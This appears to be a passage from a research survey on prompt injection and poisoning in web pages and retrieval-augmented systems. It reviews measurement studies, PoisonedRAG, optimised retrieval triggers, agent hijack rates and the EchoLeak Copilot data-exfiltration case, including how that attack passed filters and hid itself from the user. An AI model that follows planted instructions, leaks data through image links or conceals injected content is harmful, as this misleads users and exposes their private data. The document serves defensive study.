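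The systems addressed do not include ad reviewers or moderation tools, and the listed purposes do not include payment fraud. These omissions are weak evidence that attackers ignore those targets. Someone trying to fool an ad reviewer doesn't need to keep the page online for long or let a public crawler see it, and the text may only claim that the ad has already passed its checks.

### How long the instructions stay

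Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the 9,676 Common Crawl pages. They found copies from about a year earlier for 8,620 pages, and 65.8% of those copies already had an instruction. The share was 77.3% six months before the crawl and 93.1% three months before. Many of the instructions had therefore been online long enough for several rounds of crawling and indexing.

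These shares cover only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025. A page whose owner added one in 2024 and deleted it the following spring is not in the sample. The figures therefore don't measure how long a typical instruction stays up or whether the total is growing.

A later check suggests more turnover. In January 2026, the researchers reloaded the pages that had instructions in HTML elements and found that 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions were gone. Some disappeared because job listings expired or pages were edited. Others may have been missing because the site served a different version to the automated browser, although the researchers reloaded pages by hand to look for this.

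### What Google, Unit 42 and Forcepoint found

Google's threat-intelligence team published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. The team searched for common phrases, then used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page. People reviewed the remaining passages. This should filter out tutorials with less work than reading every match by hand, but a model that reads planted instructions to classify them is itself open to injection.

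Most of the planted instructions Google found came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. One owner hid a line asking AI assistants to change their tone and tweet like a bird. Some owners asked assistants to add useful context when summarizing their page, which Google considers benign. Some businesses asked assistants to recommend them over competitors, and several of these promotional texts were more elaborate and seemed to come from automated search-marketing software. Other owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

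Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious. It found few attempts at data theft, and these were less sophisticated than methods researchers had already published. It thought the file-deletion commands were unlikely to work. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

That increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers, so it could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites, or whether it adjusted for differences in size between the monthly archives. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, one host had the same instruction on 548 pages, so a single owner who edits a site template can change a page count substantially. Google predicts that attacks will become more numerous and sophisticated, partly because of this trend and partly because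 it thinks AI agents are becoming more valuable targets, and the second reason seems stronger.

Unit 42 reports a more hostile mix of instructions. The most common aim in its data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and bypassing AI content moderation at 9.5%. Destructive commands made up only about 1% of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues collected. Unit 42 used telemetry, which is data from a security company's own monitoring, and it doesn't explain how pages entered the sample or how many there were.

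The missing total matters most for the 9.5% moderation figure. About three-quarters of Unit 42's pages contained one instruction, but the scam page aimed at an ad checker contained 24. If Unit 42 counted each instruction separately and found only about 250 in total, that page alone would account for the 9.5%. The page shows that someone has tried to attack an AI reviewer, but the percentage is poor evidence that such attacks are widespread.

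Forcepoint's Sewani searched live sites for four trigger phrases, such as "If you are an LLM", and described ten planted instructions. Four were in HTML comments, four in text hidden by styling, one in meta tags and one in plain view. Two were attempts to get money, one through step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 by PayPal and the other through a donation link. Others were instructions to provide a secret API key, delete files or visit a site's administration page.

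Several of the ten look less threatening than their labels. Sewani classes a hidden copyright notice as denial of service because it tells the model to write a poem about corn instead of answering. Another text credits a blog's author, suggests hiring him, and asks the model to repeat the word "cows". A third is labelled "AI funnies" in the page's source. The text that requests an API key also tells the model not to give away "the flag", a term from security puzzles, so it may be part of a game. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also describes several of the cases as "fairly innocuous".

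Sewani suspects organised tooling because different sites use the same templates. Help Net Security, comparing the Google and Forcepoint reports, says neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues saw far more reuse than Sewani but found no sign of coordination. People copying a well-known joke or anti-scraping snippet from each other would also produce this reuse.

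The surveys also overlap. The site with the PayPal directions appears in both Unit 42's report and Sewani's. Another of Sewani's cases is an invisible line that sends readers to the site's own address and ends with "Stop here". It closely matches a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on one host. If it is the same site, one of Sewani's ten cases accounts for 8% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection.

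### Newer counts

The most recent scan covers only HTTP headers. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) reported that 7,959 sites in a recent Common Crawl edition sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 of the finds were injection attempts. Andrews writes for Signals Corps, a company that sells security for AI agents and would have reason to report a larger threat, which makes the low count somewhat more credible. According to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026), the scan covered 217,097,223 responses, and most of the headers direct agents to a tool server or to llms.txt, a file in which a site describes itself for language models. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* gives three examples of the attempts. One asked for a particular number, another asked for the reply "meow", and a third came from a research honeypot.

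The thirty attempts and the thousands of header instances from October 2025 are probably counted in different units. Andrews appears to count sites. Khodayari and colleagues found header instructions on at most 179 hosts in a Common Crawl sample more than five times as large. Counted by site, the two rates are about the same, and there is no clear sign that header instructions became more or less common over the year. Signals Corps has since read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

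Planted instructions on social media remain largely uncounted. Google said in April that it was keeping social media for a separate study, which it had apparently not published by mid-October 2026. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked at Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write the posts, and classed 13,799 of 137,014 items (10%) as injections, more than ten thousand times the rate per page in Common Crawl. But one very active agent skewed the sample, and the 18.85% that Keane gives for an earlier collection doesn't match his own counts, which work out at 8.8%. Results from a single platform can mislead, and these provide little evidence about sites where people post.

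Phrase searches can also miss fraud that doesn't sound like an injection. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one of the payment sites that Zscaler found, which pretended to offer a Python library. Hidden text told AI agents how to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency, a request that doesn't need to mention previous instructions. Zscaler linked the person behind the site to ten code repositories tied to similar sites. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment, but there is no evidence that a real agent did, because the attacker's wallet had received some money but never the amount the site asked for.

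| Survey | Material searched | Places covered | Unit counted | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus Censys and Shodan | Headers, page source, files such as sitemaps | Every instance | 1.2 billion addresses; 15,387 instances |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | HTML and extracted text | Unclear | 2–3 billion pages per edition; no count of finds |
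| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Page content and scripts; no mention of headers | Unclear | Unpublished |
| Sewani | Live sites with four trigger phrases | Page source | Selected cases | Ten cases |
| Andrews | One Common Crawl edition | Headers only | Apparently sites | 217 million responses; 30 attempts |

### Are the instructions visible to visitors?

Visible plain text was the most common way to deliver instructions in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues classed 236 of 15,387 instances (1.5%) as visible. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two teams included in their totals and how they defined "visible".

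Headers, comments, structured data and metadata are invisible by nature and together make up 70% of the larger collection. Unit 42's published list of delivery methods doesn't include headers. Khodayari and colleagues tested visibility only for the 4,608 instructions in HTML elements. By then, many of these had disappeared or were on pages that no longer loaded, so they could judge only 2,939, of which 236 (8%) were visible.

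Counting every instance also gives more weight to sites that repeat a hidden text many times. Visible instructions appeared on 34 hosts, and hidden ones in HTML elements appeared on 139. At least a fifth of the hosts had an instruction that people could see.

| What goes into the total | Visible share |
|---|---|
| All 15,387 instances | 1.5% |
| The 4,608 instances in HTML elements | 5.1% |
| The 2,939 that the researchers could still judge | 8.0% |
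| Hosts instead of instances | About 20% or more |
| Unit 42's delivery methods | 37.8% |

Different definitions of "visible" probably explain much of the remaining difference. Khodayari and colleagues treated text as hidden if it lay outside the visible part of the browser window, as 1,802 instances did. If they checked the window without scrolling down, an ordinary footer would count as hidden. That would fit their results, since few of the 236 visible instructions were in footers or sidebars and most were at the top left of the page. Both of Unit 42's published examples of visible text were in footers.

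They also counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility threshold for comfortable reading. Many people can read grey text that falls short of it. This condition applied to 2,397 instances, but since one instruction could meet several conditions, it isn't possible to say how many would become visible under a looser rule. If all 1,802 instances outside the window were plain footers with nothing else hiding them, 69% of the 2,939 would be visible. The real figure is surely lower, but it could easily be as high as Unit 42's 37.8%.

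Unit 42's sample is unclear, but its percentage is more relevant to systems that extract text from pages, because those systems don't receive headers. A filter that removed only hidden text could leave a substantial minority of the instructions in place.

### Does a "do not use this page" notice belong in the same count as fraud?

Unit 42 rates anti-scraping notices as low severity but includes them in the same statistics as scams. Google separates deterrence from its malicious category. Khodayari and colleagues count both and label the notices defensive.

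A single count of planted instructions, whatever their purpose, helps developers who build indexers estimate how often such instructions could disrupt indexing. A notice and a scam reach the model in the same way, and a model that obeys either may drop the page or return something other than what the developer asked for.

A single count of planted instructions is a misleading estimate of how many people are attacking AI systems, because it includes owners' requests about their own work, such as "do not train on this content", placed where the intended reader will find them. Complying with such a request cheats nobody, and a company that wants to respect owners' wishes may prefer that the model comply, whereas complying with a scam is always a failure. A compliance rate measured on a mixture of the two can't show how safe a system is.

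Unit 42's article opens with a directive for AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed a match if the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader. That test is so broad that this sensible precaution would count as a planted instruction.

Sorting planted instructions by the action they request is more reliable than sorting them by motive, which researchers usually have to guess. For example, Unit 42 gives its highest severity rating to a copyright notice in the footer of a personal website because the notice also asks for a company's contact details. A request to leave the page out of a dataset affects only the site owner's text. An order to return random numbers damages someone else's output, even when the owner's grievance is fair, and an order to send money or approve an advertisement harms people who have no part in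 the dispute.

Some site owners may use such orders because AI crawlers don't consistently obey robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the web may need a more expressive, enforceable way for owners to state how machines can use their pages. If AI companies honoured such a system, owners would have less reason to address the model directly, and a reviewer or indexer could treat any remaining instructions with more suspicion.

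## How does a planted page get from the web into a retrieval system's answer?

A planted instruction can get lost at almost any point between a web page and a RAG system's answer. Before the language model can follow the instruction, the system has to collect the page, keep the instruction when it cleans the text, store it in a chunk, select that chunk for somebody's question and paste it into the prompt. Researchers have measured the later stages many times, with very different results, but have mostly assumed that the earlier ones succeed.

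### From the page to the index

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes into a document store. An attacker can publish a web page and wait for a crawler to index it, or send a document through a channel the operator already accepts, such as product reviews or support tickets. On the crawler route, the operator's software determines which sites it visits and how often, and it may discard pages that look like duplicates or spam.

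The software then reduces each page to text, and the extractor it uses determines which hidden passages survive. Next, a splitter cuts the text into chunks. For *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) surveyed three popular toolkits for building RAG systems and collected the settings their documentation recommends. The default chunk is 1,000 characters long and shares 200 characters with its neighbour. LangChain, one of the three toolkits, has a splitter that cuts at line breaks, then at spaces if a piece is still too long, and as a last resort at the character limit.

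The software stores each chunk's embedding together with its text in a vector database, which can find nearby embeddings quickly.

### Similarity search and the top k

To compare a question's embedding q with a chunk's embedding c, the system calculates their cosine similarity:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The system computes the top of the fraction by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the products. The bottom is the product of the embeddings' lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. The system then keeps the k chunks with the highest values, where k is typically 5 or 6.

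Suppose someone asks how to protect a garden bench from rain, and the question's embedding is (4, 3), which has length 5. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The first chunk in the table has the embedding (12, 5), which has length 13, so its similarity to the question is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or about 0.97.

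| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: oiling a wooden bench | (12, 5) | 0.97 |
| Honest: choosing a waterproof cover | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| Honest: storing furniture in winter | (8, 15) | 0.91 |
| Planted: an instruction on its own | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Planted: the same instruction after a paragraph on bench care | (24, 7) | 0.94 |

With k set to 3, the bare instruction scores below all three honest chunks, so the model never receives it. The version with a paragraph on bench care scores 0.94 and replaces the chunk on winter storage, which scores 0.91, in third place. To be retrieved, a planted chunk only has to score higher than the kth-best honest chunk.

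Mu and colleagues describe hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, as the mainstream approach. A system may also reorder the results with a reranker, which is slower but more accurate than the first search. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) uses a test pipeline in which the search fetches ten documents and the reranker keeps five.

The simplest way to build the prompt is to paste in all the surviving chunks along with the question. De Stefano and colleagues describe other methods. For example, the model can draft an answer from one chunk and revise it with each of the others. It can also answer from each chunk separately and then merge the answers or keep the best one, but then it reads a planted chunk with no legitimate text beside it.

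### How chunking separates an instruction from its topic

A planted instruction relies on the text around it to match users' questions, but the splitter can put that text in a different chunk. For example, a long page might open with 1,000 characters of advice on oiling benches and continue with delivery charges, and its owner might put a 150-character instruction in the delivery section, starting at character 1,300. With the default settings and cuts at fixed lengths, the first chunk covers characters 1 to 1,000 and the second covers 801 to 1,800. A question about oiling retrieves the first chunk, which has the advice but not the instruction, so the instruction reaches the model only if someone asks about delivery.

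Developers overlap chunks so that useful facts aren't split between them, and the overlap also keeps short planted instructions whole. If neighbouring chunks share 200 characters, any passage shorter than that appears whole in at least one of them.

De Stefano and colleagues tested documents that contained a false answer and some extra text meant to attract a particular question. When the extra text came directly before the false answer, the system gave the false answer to 27.4% of questions, averaged over five variants of the attack. When the extra text was at the top of the document, the figure was 18.3%, about the same as the 19.3% for documents without it. The researchers say better placement typically doubles the rate, but it did so for only one of the five variants.

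### The two conditions and PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack, which later surveys still use. Under the retrieval condition, the planted text must be among the k texts that the system selects for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when it has that text as context. The attack can be stated as an optimisation problem in which the attacker adds a set of texts to the store to maximise the share of target questions that get the attacker's chosen answers.

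A planted text rarely works unless it is both retrieved and able to make the model give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a corpus of 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. Planted texts that merely repeated the question took all the top places in the retrieval results, but the attacker's answer appeared only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to force the answer were never retrieved and succeeded 2% of the time. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one resembling the question and one written by GPT-4 to support the false answer.

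They chose 100 factual questions for each of three corpora, planted five texts per question, and gave the model the top five results. In a comparison attack, they replaced the false facts with an instruction to give a certain answer whenever the model received the question. The table shows the results for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. "Retrieved" is the share of the five planted texts that reached the top five.

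| Corpus | False facts retrieved | False facts succeeded | Instructions retrieved | Instructions succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) | 96% | 97% | 73% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (5.2 million) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO (8.8 million) | 89% | 91% | 75% | 71% |

A planted false fact contains no instructions, so it isn't strictly a prompt injection. The model treats the fact as true and carries out its normal task. A defence that checks only for commands would therefore miss false facts, which were the more effective attack in this comparison.

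Retrieval explains only part of the gap. On HotpotQA, where nearly all the texts of both kinds reached the model, the instructions did almost as well as the false facts. But when the researchers planted the false facts on Natural Questions without the part that resembled the question, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, even though only 48% of the texts reached the top five. The instructions were retrieved more often than these shortened texts but succeeded less often.

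The highest success rates come from a set-up that favours the attacker. The attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, so the planted texts can displace every legitimate source. Success fell when the system retrieved more than five texts. A later attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one planted text per question and reportedly outperforms earlier methods. Zou and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the questions in advance. When they reworded the questions before searching, success fell to between 79% and 93%, so small differences in phrasing offer little protection.

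It is harder to test whether an attacker can guess the topic people will ask about. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack and found that 33 assume a fixed target known beforehand, while the other 31 aim at a wider range of future questions or records. An attacker who wants to corrupt answers about one product can probably predict many of the questions, but affecting answers to whatever people happen to ask is much harder.

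### "Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier"

In many tests of indirect prompt injection, the planted text was certain to reach the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) object in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that such tests show what happens after the text is retrieved, but not whether it would be retrieved. In some tests, the user asks about the latest email, which the attacker sent. In others, the document store holds a single malicious text, or the user's question has to contain special trigger words.

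They tested retrieval on 11 public corpora, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and covering subjects such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. For each corpus, they drew 100 questions, planted one item per question, and checked whether it reached the top five results. The item told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question was. On its own, the item never reached the top five in any corpus.

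That zero applies to a narrow case, in which the item contained only the instruction and so had no subject in common with the questions. An instruction on a real page usually shares its chunk with the page's own text, and a chunk about oiling benches will still be retrieved for questions about oiling benches if it contains an extra sentence. In De Stefano and colleagues' tests, where the planted documents discussed the subject of the question, nearly two of the six retrieved chunks came from the planted document without any optimisation. Getting an instruction retrieved is therefore much easier for the owner of a relevant page than for an attacker with an irrelevant text.

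Chang and colleagues added a "trigger fragment" to an irrelevant text to get it retrieved. The fragment is a short string of tokens that moves the text's embedding towards that of the target question. A search program finds the string by scoring many candidates and concentrating on those that score well. The attacker must be able to submit text to the embedding model and receive embeddings, but needs no access to the model's internals or the document store. With commercial embedding services, the search cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question.

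Five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven of the 11 corpora. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but with about 15 tokens the retrieval rate was typically above 80%. The size of the corpus made no visible difference. Success depended on how well the honest documents matched the question, so questions that few good sources cover are the easiest targets. The researchers measured this match by the similarity of the fifth-best honest document. That similarity averaged 0.64 on a medical corpus, where every attack succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed.

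The abstract's claim of near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models combines two tests. The researchers used one default model for the 11 benchmarks and compared the eight models on a single corpus of financial questions. When they optimised the trigger for each model, the attack worked almost perfectly on all eight, including commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba.

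Triggers often worked less well on models other than the one they were built for. Those built with a small Qwen model achieved only 10% retrieval on OpenAI's, although those built with OpenAI's averaged 74% across the models tested. With OpenAI's embeddings, moving a trigger from the start of the text to position 20 cut retrieval from 80% to nearly zero. An indexer that adds the page title to the start of every chunk might therefore disrupt such a trigger by accident. An attacker who knew about the title could probably allow for it, since triggers optimised for the end of the text still reached 60%.

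### Does the model obey once the chunk arrives?

Chang and colleagues tested the same "Yes" instruction, with a trigger, in complete RAG systems built on 11 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. Most models gave the forced answer on nearly every question. The researchers conclude that almost any language model can be reliably hijacked once the system retrieves the text.

Their own tests on agents don't support such a broad claim. They used one person's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, and ten questions that its owner might ask. For each question, they planted one email and then ran the agent five times. The table gives results for the version of the email that contained both a trigger and the user's question. The system retrieved that email in at least 98% of runs for every task.

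| What the planted email asked for | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the instructions into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals login keys (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of script (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

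Retrieval was almost constant, so the spread from 2% to 98% comes from what happened after it. GPT-4o rarely ran the script as a single agent, but the rate jumped to 80% in the version with several agents. The researchers tentatively attribute the jump to the fact that the agent that ran code saw only a script from a "trusted" teammate, and never the suspicious email or the user's request. They also adapted the instruction for that version, so the change of set-up may not fully explain the jump. Both models date from 2024, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

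Getting text retrieved was also easier from a mailbox than from a large corpus. An email that just repeated the user's question was retrieved in every run of four of the five task set-ups. In the task where the email had to copy itself, it was retrieved in 56% of runs with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o mini. In these tests the agents often rewrote the user's question before searching, sometimes beyond recognition, but the optimised trigger still worked.

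Chang and colleagues did not test reranking or hybrid search, and say that either might weaken the attack. An optimised trigger, a string of tokens chosen to shift an embedding, may contain few of the words in the question, so word matching could rank it low. A reranker may also give it little weight. De Stefano and colleagues tested three rerankers against planted documents that were mostly readable and on topic. Two made little difference, and the third reduced the attacks but also halved the system's normal performance. These results are weak evidence about optimised triggers, because rerankers are designed to favour documents that discuss the question.

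### Results for complete pipelines

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, each with a planted and a clean version. The planted instructions were in invisible page elements, text positioned off-screen, alt text, labels for screen readers, or text containing zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. The pipeline cut the pages into chunks, retrieved five by default, and gave them to one of four open models with a warning not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text.

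The models followed a planted instruction on 24.9% of queries when the system had no other defence, and on 4.7% with all the defences that Guo and Wei tested. The rate was highest for instructions in invisible elements, at 34.0%, and lowest for those in screen-reader labels, at 9.6%. On a separate set of 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums, the undefended rate was 22.7%, and it rose to 28.9% when the researchers adapted the instructions' wording.

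These rates cover the whole pipeline after the pages were collected. A rate of 24.9% could mean that the planted chunk always reached the model and the model obeyed about a quarter of the time, or that it arrived half the time and the model obeyed about half of those instructions. Guo and Wei don't report the two stages separately, so an operator can't tell from their figure which one to work on. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of AI search, separately records whether a planted page reaches the model's context, and it counts a hijack only if the model visibly carries out the injected task.

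De Stefano and colleagues tested planting false answers instead of commands. Their store held Wikipedia articles that answered 119 questions, along with 3,000 unrelated documents. Before any attack, the system answered 74.8% of the questions correctly. With one planted document per question and no optimisation, it gave the false answer 19.3% of the time and mixed the true and false answers another 18.5%. Repeating the question next to the false answer, the best-performing variant in the placement test, raised the share of purely false answers to 38.7%.

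That is far below PoisonedRAG's 97%, and the number of planted texts probably explains much of the difference. De Stefano and colleagues' planted document competed with an honest article on the same question, and their system usually retrieved chunks from both. When they planted six documents per question, the success rate rose to about 60%. Adding four honest documents on the same subject lowered it to about 45%.

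The number of chunks given to the model, k, seems to have opposite effects on planted false facts and planted instructions. In both PoisonedRAG and *Rag 'n Roll*, a larger k tended to weaken the attack, whereas Guo and Wei found that going from three chunks to ten slightly increased compliance with planted instructions. A likely reason is that an extra honest chunk can contradict a false fact but doesn't cancel a command, while a larger k gives a planted chunk more chances to be included. An operator who raises k to get better-supported answers may therefore make injection slightly easier. Guo and Wei also varied chunk size, which changed the success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points.

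### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a site owner plants an instruction on a page about bench care. Using invented figures, say a particular RAG system's index has a 0.5 chance of containing the instruction. If it does, the system has a 0.2 chance of giving the model the chunk containing it for a relevant question. If the model receives the chunk, it has a 0.04 chance of following the instruction, close to the compliance rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain text.

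0.5 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.004

The attack succeeds on 4 in every 1,000 relevant questions, averaged over many systems. The rate is 8 in 1,000 for systems that have indexed the instruction and zero for the others, so an operator who finds the instruction in the index should use 8 in 1,000.

Better retrieval alone doesn't make this attack reliable. If an optimised trigger raises the chance of retrieval to 0.95, the average success rate rises to 19 in 1,000. If the attacker also finds a wording that the model obeys a quarter of the time, the rate rises to about 119 in 1,000, thirty times the original rate.

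*SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, points out that each retrieval step gives an agent another chance to encounter planted text. If an agent makes five searches, each with an independent 0.2 chance of retrieving the chunk, the chance of retrieving it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. The average success rate then rises from 4 to about 13 in 1,000, even if the model gets only one chance to obey. Real searches for the same task tend to return the same pages, so the increase would usually be smaller.

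Indexing is the least certain stage because these tests don't measure it, although obedience has the widest range of measured values. De Stefano and colleagues assume the system has correctly indexed the malicious documents. Zou and colleagues add the planted texts directly to the store, as do Chang and colleagues. Guo and Wei run theirs through a cleaning step, but they choose which pages enter it. The closest figure is an estimate, cited by Zou and colleagues, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Wikipedia is unusually open, so that estimate doesn't show how often a commercial crawler would find an unknown page, accept it and keep the instruction. An operator could measure this for one system by publishing harmless pages with unique phrases and checking which phrases appear in the index.

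## What can a poisoned entry do once it sits in an index?

A poisoned entry is an index record containing a planted instruction or a false statement written to mislead a model. It can keep affecting answers after the site owner corrects the original page, and it can affect everyone who shares the index. If a language model helps build the index, the damage may start before anyone asks a question.

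### What an index adds to a single visit

A planted instruction in an index can affect the response to every question that retrieves it, while one on a page fetched for a single user can affect only that user's task. Xu and colleagues identify this persistence across questions and sessions as a feature of attacks that begin in the document store. The exposure lasts until the crawler returns to the page, detects the change and replaces every chunk made from the old version.

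With the invented figures from the earlier bench example, a system that has indexed the instruction gives an altered answer to 8 in every 1,000 relevant questions. If its users ask 500 such questions a week, it gives about four altered answers a week and roughly 100 in six months, even if the shop owner deleted the line in the first week.

Indexing also removes signs that might have made a reader suspicious. The extractor discards the styling that hid a sentence, and the splitter can separate a stranger's comment from the commenter's name. An employee who inspects the stored chunk sees a plain sentence with a web address attached.

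The text then reaches the model from the application's own database, often under a heading such as "reference material". That heading may affect the model less than one would expect, since Ye and colleagues found that models identify a passage's source largely by its style. The surrounding software is probably a bigger problem, because a developer who scans incoming web pages may see no reason to scan passages from the company's own store. Users also tend to read the answer as the company's.

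### Instructions obeyed while the index is being built

A basic indexer has no language model that could follow an instruction, but many newer indexers call one. Mu and colleagues list knowledge graphs and contextual chunking among the techniques developers now use to improve retrieval, and both can involve calls to a language model.

| Indexing step | What the model reads | What an obeyed instruction could change |
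|---|---|---|
| Summarising | A page or a group of chunks | The stored summary, which later answers may use in place of the page |
| Tagging | A page or chunk | Topic, date or quality labels that decide which searches include the entry |
| Adding context to chunks | The whole document and one chunk at a time | The note stored with each chunk, and therefore the chunk's embedding |
| Extracting entities | Each chunk | The people, products and relationships recorded in a knowledge graph |

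If a summariser follows the instruction on the bench page, it writes "award-winning bench" into the stored summary. An entity extractor might record a link between the bench and an award that doesn't exist. The stored record then contains the false claim but not the instruction that produced it, so a later scan for suspicious commands finds nothing.

Adding context to chunks helps attackers. Chunking often separates an instruction from the text that matches users' questions, but here the model rereads the whole document for every chunk, so an instruction in the delivery section can affect the note attached to the paragraph on oiling. The attacker also gets one attempt per chunk. On a page with 20 chunks, a model that complies 3.9% of the time, as Khodayari and colleagues' models did on plain text, would write at least one altered note with probability 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%, if the attempts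 were independent. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because the same model reads much the same text each time.

An injection that succeeds at this stage also concentrates the harm in a few systems. Suppose the summariser has a 4% chance of following the injected instruction, and a relevant question has a 20% chance of retrieving the summary. Averaged over many systems, 0.8% of relevant questions still get a false answer, assuming the answering model repeats what the summary says. But all of those false answers come from 4% of the systems, where 20% of relevant questions get one. An operator who tests a few indexes could easily miss an affected one.

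There is little direct evidence for this route. Xu and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to April 2026, places the problem of instructions in retrieved text after retrieval, and has no category for a model that follows one while building the index. It lists three studies that attack graph-based RAG, but describes them only as manipulating the graph's evidence or reasoning, which an attacker can do with false statements alone. The closest measurements come from tests of ordinary summarising by Khodayari and colleagues and by Gibney. A summariser used for indexing does the same job, so it would probably follow such instructions some of the time. Those tests didn't store the summaries and check what later users received.

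### EchoLeak: outside text beside private data

The best documented case of outside text reaching a model alongside private data is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot searches a user's emails and files and, like any RAG system, puts what it finds into the model's prompt. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account.

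The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and only had to email an employee. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal business request, and Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag it. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved the email along with internal material. The model then followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the details out.

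Two further controls should have prevented this. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in one format. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but it allowed a Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses on request. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

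Press reports called the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to open a link, though they did have to use Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context. The context holds only the conversation and what Copilot has retrieved for it, so the leak is serious but doesn't include everything the employee could read.

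Microsoft finished a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip some links and images from incoming external content, and report options to stop Copilot from accessing external messages in certain contexts. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

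Nobody has reported a real victim of EchoLeak. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* includes Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access user data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That seems too strong, since the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests. The method also had precedents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email made the assistant collect inbox data and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click.

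### What carries over from email to web pages

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Any system with all three is at risk, however the text reaches it. A system that stores pages crawled from suppliers' websites alongside a company's contracts has the first two, and it has the third if its answer window loads outside images.

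An attacker can send an email to a chosen person, and it lands in a store that Copilot already searches. A web page is retrieved only after a crawler has found it and someone asks a matching question, and its author usually can't choose who that will be, but one page can enter the indexes of many companies. Web pages are also easier to keep apart from private data, because the operator knows they all came from outside, whereas a mailbox mixes messages from colleagues and strangers.

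An index that holds only public pages has much less to leak. The model may still see the user's question and earlier conversation, which can be sensitive. Otherwise the main danger is a bad answer.

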